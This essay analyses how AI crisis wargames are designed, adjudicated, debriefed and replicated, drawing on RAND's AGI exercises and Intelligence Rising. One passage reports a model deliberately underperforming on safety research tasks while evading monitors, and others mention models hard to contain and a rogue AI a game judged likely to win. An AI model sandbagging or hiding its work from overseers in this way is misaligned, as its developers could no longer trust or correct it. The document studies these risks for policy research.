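Unreleased models raise a different difficulty. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Jones noted that a control group answering a team's questions has to know what information the real government would have, when, and from which source. For an unreleased model, this depends on what the company has disclosed, so the control group has to decide how an American company behaves before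 it can answer the American team's factual questions about the model.

Axios also found staff debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, so even a single company may not act as a unified group. The AI Futures exercise can assign a company's leaders and its safety team to different players. A company team in Intelligence Rising can argue internally but must submit a single set of actions.

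### The price of another team

Every actor that becomes a team may affect every other team, so with *n* teams the control group may have to reconcile the actions of n(n−1)/2 pairs. Two teams make one pair, four make six, and ten make 45.

The cryptography case needs at least two companies, the United States, Britain and a rival government. These five teams exceed Jones's limit of four and make ten pairs. The AI Futures exercise has eight to 14 players, most with a role of their own, making 28 to 91 pairs. If its facilitator spent an entire half-hour turn on 91 pairs, each would get about 20 seconds.

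Counting pairs of teams exaggerates the work in some ways. Many pairs have nothing to settle in a given turn, and players who can talk face to face work out deals without a referee. MIT's first game ran with ten teams this way. But the count also leaves out agreements among three or more teams, and somebody still has to decide the consequences of the deals.

The Endgame had about 40 players in teams of about three, which makes roughly 13 teams and 78 pairs of teams, and play lasted an hour and a half. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, by a participant, describes the game as extremely interesting but "too lightweight and underdeveloped", and attributes this to the designer's limited time and the need to suit the audience. The number of teams and the short playing time support this explanation, since under those conditions a game master has to let most actions pass without working out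 their effects.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues make a reasonable defence of small games. They argue that a game with four teams can still produce a fairly plausible story because a very few companies, and the states that govern them, have most of the power over how AI develops. The cryptography case supports them to some extent, since two companies and one government made most of the early decisions. A small game becomes less convincing once a discovery spreads, because the outcome then depends on allies, banks and everyone else who has to replace their software.

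Language models could play additional actors, as *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* proposes, but someone would still have to judge each added character's interactions. A company could also be a subteam of its country's team, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff were in some older games. But subteams advise and carry out orders, so this would bring back the obedience that a separate company team is meant to remove.

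### AI as an event, a tool or a player

Jones wanted the actors in a game to be "somewhat predictable, albeit controversially so". Specialists on the Soviet Union could disagree about Moscow's next move and still agree that most conceivable moves were absurd. Each of the three ways of including an AI deals with this condition differently.

RAND treats the AI as an event, so only the scenario writers have to predict its behaviour. This keeps the players' attention on their own government, but an event can't respond to what they do. If the players try to negotiate with the AI or set a trap for it, the exercise has no way to determine whether they succeeded.

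Intelligence Rising mostly treats AI as a tool. Until the final roll for safety, dice determine what research produces. The AI makes no choices of its own, so it is more predictable than any government.

The format poorly represents cases like the one OpenAI reported in November 2026 in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16 per cent when it presented the work as capabilities research.

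The facilitator of Intelligence Rising could imitate such a model by secretly removing a die from every safety project. If one success is enough to finish a project, going from three dice to two lowers the chance of finishing from 70 to 56 per cent. Players would probably blame bad luck. The rule would take the facilitator almost no time to apply, and it would give teams a reason to check their own AI's work, which they otherwise have no cause to doubt.

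When a human plays the AI, it can respond to everything the other players do, but, as Adler recognised, the human has to guess what a much cleverer system would do. OpenAI's finding makes that guess look even harder, because an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap between the two kinds of work, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause of the change. If a developer with full access to both models can be surprised by the newer one, a player has little chance of predicting a system several generations ahead.

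Current models are still easier to study than the Soviet leadership was. Researchers can give a model the same task a thousand times and change one detail, which was impossible with the Politburo. A crisis involving an AI much like today's may therefore satisfy Jones's condition quite well. The condition becomes harder to meet as game time passes, because each jump introduces a system that nobody has tested. A game with long jumps and a player for the AI has both problems.

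Organisers could avoid part of this problem by predicting what the AI can do and leaving its motives open. The AI's player could have a fact book listing the computers and network connections the AI can use and the people who can switch it off, just as a Cold War team had a list of its forces. The facilitator could then reject an impossible plan without claiming to know how a superintelligence thinks. The list would still need updating as the AI improved, and a clever enough system might find a route that isn't on it.

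A game can use a language model as a player without making AI an actor in the crisis. When ChatGPT plays Russia, as in the game Wolfe describes, specialists can compare its moves with what they know of Moscow, so the role meets Jones's condition. That comparison becomes difficult when the role itself is an AI that does not exist yet.

### Ruling on technical facts

Suppose a team orders a division to the border and the control group has to decide when it arrives. Officers can look at the distance and the roads and estimate three days. They may be wrong by a day, but armies have moved divisions many times, and a player who knows the subject can object to an implausible answer.

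If a company in the game announces that its new AI is safe to deploy, the facilitator has no past cases of superintelligence to consult, and experts disagree widely about whether such a claim would be true. Their disagreement may be the reason for holding the game. If one facilitator gives an AI an 80 per cent chance of being safe and another gives it 20 per cent, the same moves would end well in about 16 of 20 games run by the first and four of 20 run by the second.

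Jones did not want free-form games to settle technical questions, and he left the performance of specific equipment to computer simulations and detailed war games. When a team ran into a problem that needed long calculations, he told it to use a quick approximation and study the problem properly afterwards. This works when a rough answer is close enough, but a rough answer to whether an AI is deceiving its developers is much less useful, because being wrong could reverse the result of the game.

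The designs also differ in when they settle whether the AI is safe. Intelligence Rising rolls for safety after a team has decided to deploy, so before then a safety test has nothing to discover and research can only improve the odds. The AI Futures exercise draws the AI's goals at the start, so the company's safety team can try to discover them while the AI's player tries to hide them. The early draw is better for studying how people judge an AI they can't see into, while the late roll suits a game about how much rivals will spend on safety.

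Verifying a pause is a different kind of problem, because a country that cheats knows it is cheating. The facilitator has to decide what the others can detect. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain why verification is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Inspectors can observe nuclear infrastructure, but military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need intrusive access to a country's military and economic secrets.

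In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator makes cheating harder if the teams have put more effort into verification. The rule is sensible for a four-hour game, but it assumes that effort can make inspection reliable, which Vaynman and Volpe doubt. A treaty may therefore hold in the game only because the facilitator was optimistic about inspectors.

Even the measure of AI capability can be in dispute. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A facilitator must take a side in this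 dispute before ruling that a company has broken such a limit.

Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, such as watermarks or distinct hardware. They expect companies to join to win government business and keep access to lucrative markets. In a game with two government teams, the players could agree to this in a single move without learning whether it would work. If the game also had company teams, the players could at least find out whether the offer was attractive enough and who tried to profit by staying outside.

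Organisers can sometimes avoid the technical ruling. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI. A government might attack because it fears that a rival is about to gain the ability to disarm it, even if no AI could do this. In a game about that decision, organisers can give the teams conflicting intelligence and stop play when one of them attacks or backs down, without ruling on whether the fear was justified.

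When a ruling is unavoidable, the organisers can state their assumption openly and run the game again with a different one. They can also give the ruling to a "white cell", a group that takes part only to adjudicate, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention as a way to reduce players' suspicion of the facilitator. This would have helped in the game described in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, where the players themselves judged that the AI they had unplugged would probably win. A white cell would not have known the answer either, but it could have included people who disagreed and reported how they were divided.

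Having a language model make the rulings, as Contrary Research does in its game, saves time, but the model may not be impartial when the subject is AI safety. It may be a product of one of the companies in the game, and it would be judging whether a system similar to itself can be trusted. Using models from several companies would reduce this problem but not remove it, because the models may all share mistaken ideas about AI.

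### What a simple format can still find

The simple format is still useful despite these mismatches. If a government lacks the legal authority to shut down a data centre, that is true whether AI capabilities double in four months or seven, and regardless of who plays the AI or whether anyone does. Ten officials around a table can discover this gap in two hours, and a more realistic game could easily distract them from it.

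Robot Insurgency produced several findings of this kind. The players wanted to take emergency measures but didn't know how these would affect the economy and society, so they asked for estimates. They also worried that other states would exploit the crisis, and wanted ways to deter them. Smith and colleagues note that the government would have limited ability to monitor the AI's behaviour and would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information. These findings would be useful even if the rogue agents in the scenario were unrealistic.

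The cryptography case could be just as useful to a single group of officials. They could ask who receives such a warning from a company, who decides which allies to tell, and who ensures that hospitals and banks replace their software. The exercise would be worthwhile if it showed that three departments each assumed another was responsible. Officials in the European exercises run by Shamir and colleagues similarly found that they had no agreed threshold for a national crisis.

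This defence covers only gaps inside one government. Officials may rightly conclude that they need early warnings from AI companies, but they would need a game with a company team to explore what the companies might leave out of those warnings.

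## What debriefs and after-action reports can show

When a session ends, the organisers have notes and the participants' impressions of what they learned. To produce a finding, someone has to decide what the game showed. Jones left that decision to the players, RAND's AGI programme leaves it mostly to analysts, and the Intelligence Rising study relied on the people who had run the games.

### Who decides what a game showed

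Jones treated the players as fellow researchers. They form their conclusions during play and keep them afterwards, so he wanted organisers to report a conclusion only if the players agreed with it. He gave the example of a game about a dispute between two South American countries, in which politics, economic pressure and military limits might combine in a way that no specialist at the table had foreseen. This wouldn't prove that the same thing would happen in reality, but it would be a good reason to study the dispute more broadly.

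Jones also allowed some crude counting. If several games deal with the same problem, an analyst can count how often a development recurs, but only after someone has checked each game's findings against real life. Otherwise the analyst may be counting something the game's procedure produces every time.

In RAND's exercises, a note-taker listens for the issues on which the players' decisions depend, the capabilities they want, and the playbooks they lack. The notes include needs that the players' discussion implied but no one stated. Analysts who watched the sessions then compare the notes from every run of a scenario. The procedure that Smith and colleagues describe has no step in which the players approve the result.

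Both approaches have drawbacks. Officials with a veto could strike out a finding that embarrasses their department, and a whole group can leave a game agreeing on something false. An analyst may notice what the players missed, but then the finding is partly the analyst's own. For example, the Robot Insurgency players asked which machines the government could shut down, and Smith and colleagues inferred that the government needs to know which machines of this kind are in use across the country. The inference is sensible, but the players may not have made it themselves. RAND could get much of the benefit of Jones's rule by sending the players a list of these implied needs and asking whether they agree.

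The three headings also influence what RAND finds. Because the note-takers listen for what is missing, each exercise tends to produce a list of things to build and plans to write. If a group found the government's existing powers adequate, the notes would have no obvious place for that finding, although it would be useful to whoever has to pay for the items on the list.

Intelligence Rising is less well documented. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had documentation forms for only 17 of their 43 games, so they relied on the memories of three facilitators for the other 26. Someone who had not facilitated led the collection of those memories, which gives some protection against bias. But people remember a nuclear strike better than an uneventful game, so the study may overstate how often dramatic events happened.

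Keeping better records mostly takes effort. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, found that the most useful records in the American wargaming archive generally came from games with a stenographer in the control group. These records help explain why players acted as they did. Jones thought video was hardly worth the trouble because people rarely used the recordings. Software has since made records easier to use. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes platforms that log when teams reach each milestone, what they decide and how they communicate. Such a log could show whether a group kept returning to a question on its own or only when the facilitator raised it.

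### Can a game study a problem nobody can define?

Jones reserved free-form games for problems that people understand fairly well. The organisers must be able to write a situation in which the players could try different solutions. He called less well-defined problems "not a practical candidate for gaming" and suggested a computer model for completely defined ones.

Smith and colleagues start from nearly the opposite position. Nobody has seen AGI and experts disagree about what it is, but Smith and colleagues consider games useful when people don't yet know how the parts of a problem are related or which factors matter. They cite Edward Parson's 1996 chapter "What Can You Learn from a Game?" in support.

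Parson, who worked mainly on environmental policy and negotiation, assessed four uses of games. According to *Parson* (2007), a gaming blog's summary of his chapter, he thought games unsuitable for most experiments because organisers can't repeat a complex game under controlled conditions. He doubted that games could teach decision-makers the essence of a policy problem, since this assumes that the designers have already identified it. He thought games were a promising way to combine knowledge from different fields, but few people had tried this. He thought they were most valuable for producing new insights, provided that players could challenge the game's relevance and design in a critical debrief.

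So Parson supports RAND's choice to explore AGI through games, but not everything RAND hopes to learn from them. Smith and colleagues expect the players' decisions and discussions to help identify how a problem is structured, which factors matter, and how strongly those factors are related. Players can show how strongly their advice depends on who launched an attack, because they give the advice themselves, but they can only offer opinions on how much a network shutdown would slow a rogue AI.

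Jones and RAND also agree more than these statements suggest. Jones recommended games to research groups that were just starting on a subject, even though the problems they played might later turn out to be unimportant. He also thought a game could show which of several half-suspected subproblems deserved attention first. His condition was that people understand the main features of the problem reasonably well. That is true of a pandemic or a cyberattack, even one with AI behind it, but much less true of AGI itself.

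In Two Moonshots, Predd and colleagues found that players' recommendations depended on how each player defined AGI. Jones could have called this a sign that the problem was not ready for a game, but RAND could fairly answer that officials who mean different things by AGI should find that out before a crisis.

If Jones is right, games can test solutions only to problems that people already understand. He thought a proposal that survived a series of games with different players deserved "some degree of cautious confidence", as long as its sponsor had been willing to see it fail. By this standard, an AI game could test a shutdown procedure or a system for warning allies. Most games about superintelligence would not qualify as tests, and would at most help a research group get acquainted with the subject.

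If RAND is right, games about AGI can help identify good questions, such as what information to collect, which definitions to settle and which response plans to draft. That would not mean they can show which answers are best. RAND plans to look for trends once it has run a single scenario enough times, so that its researchers can judge which policies governments should pursue. More runs would give a better estimate of what such players prefer, but all of them would be based on the same invented crisis.

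### Who was in the room

RAND's researchers first looked for officials whose current or most recent office dealt with AI policy. They then added officials from agencies that AGI might affect, people recommended by invitees or RAND's own experts, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. This is a reasonable way to find the informed players that Jones required, but it favours people who already think AI is important. A real president's advisers would probably include some who had hardly thought about AI and who might take much longer to accept that nobody was controlling the attack.

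The players of Intelligence Rising came largely from AI circles, where many people already expect a race and worry about how it will end. The contrast between RAND's two Cold War Games, described in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, suggests that the choice of players may matter, though the rules differed too.

Repeating an exercise reduces the effect of chance on which issues come up, but not the effect of whom RAND chose to invite. Suppose a worry would come up in 30 per cent of groups like RAND's. The chance that it never comes up is 24 per cent in four runs (0.7⁴) and about 3 per cent in ten (0.7¹⁰). The ten runs of Viral Uplift that Shenk and colleagues report were therefore a much more thorough search than the four of Robot Insurgency. Agreement across all runs is also stronger evidence that an issue is common among such groups when there are more runs. An issue that half of them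 would raise has a one in 16 chance of coming up in all four runs, but only about a one in 1,000 chance of coming up in all ten.

The organisers' own views can also influence the findings. Jones admitted that a free-form game reflects its designer's view of the problem to an unusual degree. In the worst case, which he had seen, the control group steers play towards a foregone conclusion and somebody later cites the game as proof. Nothing suggests that the organisers of the AI exercises do this deliberately, but the facilitators of Intelligence Rising also designed the game and wrote the paper about it, and RAND's staff wrote the scenarios, took the notes and drew the conclusions.

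RAND's researchers made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs to sharpen the discussion, and these probably improved the two-hour sessions for later groups. However, a theme that appeared only in later runs may have come from the changes. The changes can't explain the dispute over who was responsible for the attack, which came up in every run, including the first. The public's reaction came up in two runs, but Smith and colleagues don't say which two, so readers can't tell whether the changes contributed to it.

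### Running the same game again

People at RAND have argued about the value of these games since at least 1964, when Jones, Schelling and their colleague Robert Levine circulated a series of drafts on the subject. Levine republished the exchange in 1991 because the issues still seemed relevant, according to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007).

In 1971, Shubik and Brewer took up the complaint that nobody can replicate a free-form game, which came with a second complaint that such games produce nothing that leads to tangible research results. They proposed a cheap one-person computer game with fairly rigid rules, but this format loses the arguments within teams and the misunderstandings between them.

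Jones accepted that games are hard to repeat, since returning players have learned from the last game and new players bring different ideas. He didn't think this mattered much when the purpose was to understand the substance of a problem, because organisers could still see which proposals survived from one game to the next.

Niblack and Kanter (1990), in *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, tried to make the political-military game into a research tool. They wanted to record play for later analysis and to be able to change a key variable and run the crisis again. Their hypotheses were tentative. Recording and rerunning do not remove the difficulty Jones described, since a different result could come from the changed variable, from new players or from what the old players had learned. To separate these causes, organisers need to assign many groups to the different versions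 at random.

At least one crisis game has reached roughly the necessary scale. In the Hoover Institution's *International Crisis War Game* (2020), players from government, industry, universities and the military acted as a national security cabinet. Groups around the world had played it over the previous two years so that researchers could compare behaviour across countries. Schneider, who ran one series of games for three years, published the details of its design and data so that others could replicate it. She said the US Defense Department generally does not do this.

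RAND's AGI exercises could follow this example fairly easily, because they are short and every group starts from the same briefing. Suppose RAND immediately told half its groups who had launched the Robot Insurgency attack and did not tell the other half. If 80 per cent of the informed groups and 40 per cent of the others chose to call Beijing, RAND would need about 23 groups of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. That makes 46 sessions, fewer than the 52 that Girven counted in the programme's first year. However, RAND would have to run fewer scenarios and recruit players to test one question instead of to raise new ones.

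In 2025 and 2026, some researchers ran controlled experiments on AI by replacing the players with language models. *The Prompt War* (2025) varied seven features of a proposed military intervention, such as expected civilian casualties, and gave each version to a model 100 times. It argues that games in which people work with AI cannot be run often enough to isolate the causes of a decision, and that long games between models produce patterns of escalation too complicated to reveal simple causes.

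Payne's nuclear tournament is a long game between models. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once, in scenarios that Payne varied systematically. This gives much better control than a game with people, but with six games per pair across different scenarios, chance could still have a large effect on the results.

Epstein could isolate the referee's effect by keeping the moves and dice fixed. No people took part in the exercise. Epstein has not released the software that ran it, so other researchers can't simply run it again. Epstein discloses having founded a consultancy that could profit if these adjudication methods are widely adopted. None of these three experiments had officials as players, so they can't show how officials would respond to the same changes.

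### Learning, missing plans and predictions

An after-action report can easily conflate three claims that need different evidence: that the players learned something, that the government lacks a plan or an authority, and that a real government would act as the players did.

Players plausibly learn something from these games, but organisers have rarely measured it well. In a debrief, an organiser can often see that all the players now know a fact that one specialist brought to the game. Jones counted this as an important result of a game, and it's decent evidence that players pick up information. It does not show that their judgment has improved or that the lesson lasts. To test those effects, someone would have to question the players before the game, just after it and some months later, and compare them with people who had spent the same hours reading and discussing the briefing.

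Players can also learn things that aren't true. If a game's rules build in a race, players may come away more certain that a race is unavoidable. Parson's doubts about using games to teach decision-makers apply here, since the lesson is only as good as the designers' understanding of the problem.

Debriefs and after-action reports give their best evidence about missing plans and authorities, because officials can check what exists without relying on the game. Until they do, the exercise shows only that its players did not know of such a plan or authority. Eleven of the 12 players in the third Robot Insurgency run were analysts, who might easily be unaware of a classified plan. The 11 current and former officials in the fourth run were better placed to know. If a plan exists but the responsible officials have never heard of it, the government still has a problem, though a much easier one to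 fix. Claims about missing plans and authorities serve the programme's goal, which Girven describes as "not prediction but preparedness".

The exercises provide very little evidence that governments would behave as the players did. Researchers could at least compare Cold War games with real crises, as Averch and Lavin did for decisions and escalation in RAND's games.

The Pentagon's games on Vietnam can be compared with the war that followed. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that the games' findings were remarkably consistent even though the players, design and situation changed. In a 1962 game, the team playing the communist side was prepared to take years to win and thought the American team wanted only to avoid losing. The game's lesson was that if American troops went in, "they will be there for some time". The game took place two years before the Gulf of Tonkin incident,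 which led to large-scale American intervention.

This is a good argument for taking a recurring result seriously. But the players were dealing with a kind of war that had happened before, and people are more likely to remember the games that turned out to be right. The forecast was also about how the war would go, not whether the government would act on the warning, and American troops went in despite it.

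The AGI exercises have no comparable record, but their organisers could start one. Before the debrief, each official could write down what their department would do in the first day of such a crisis, not what they had just recommended. The organisers could keep the answers sealed until the next serious AI incident and then compare them with what the departments did.
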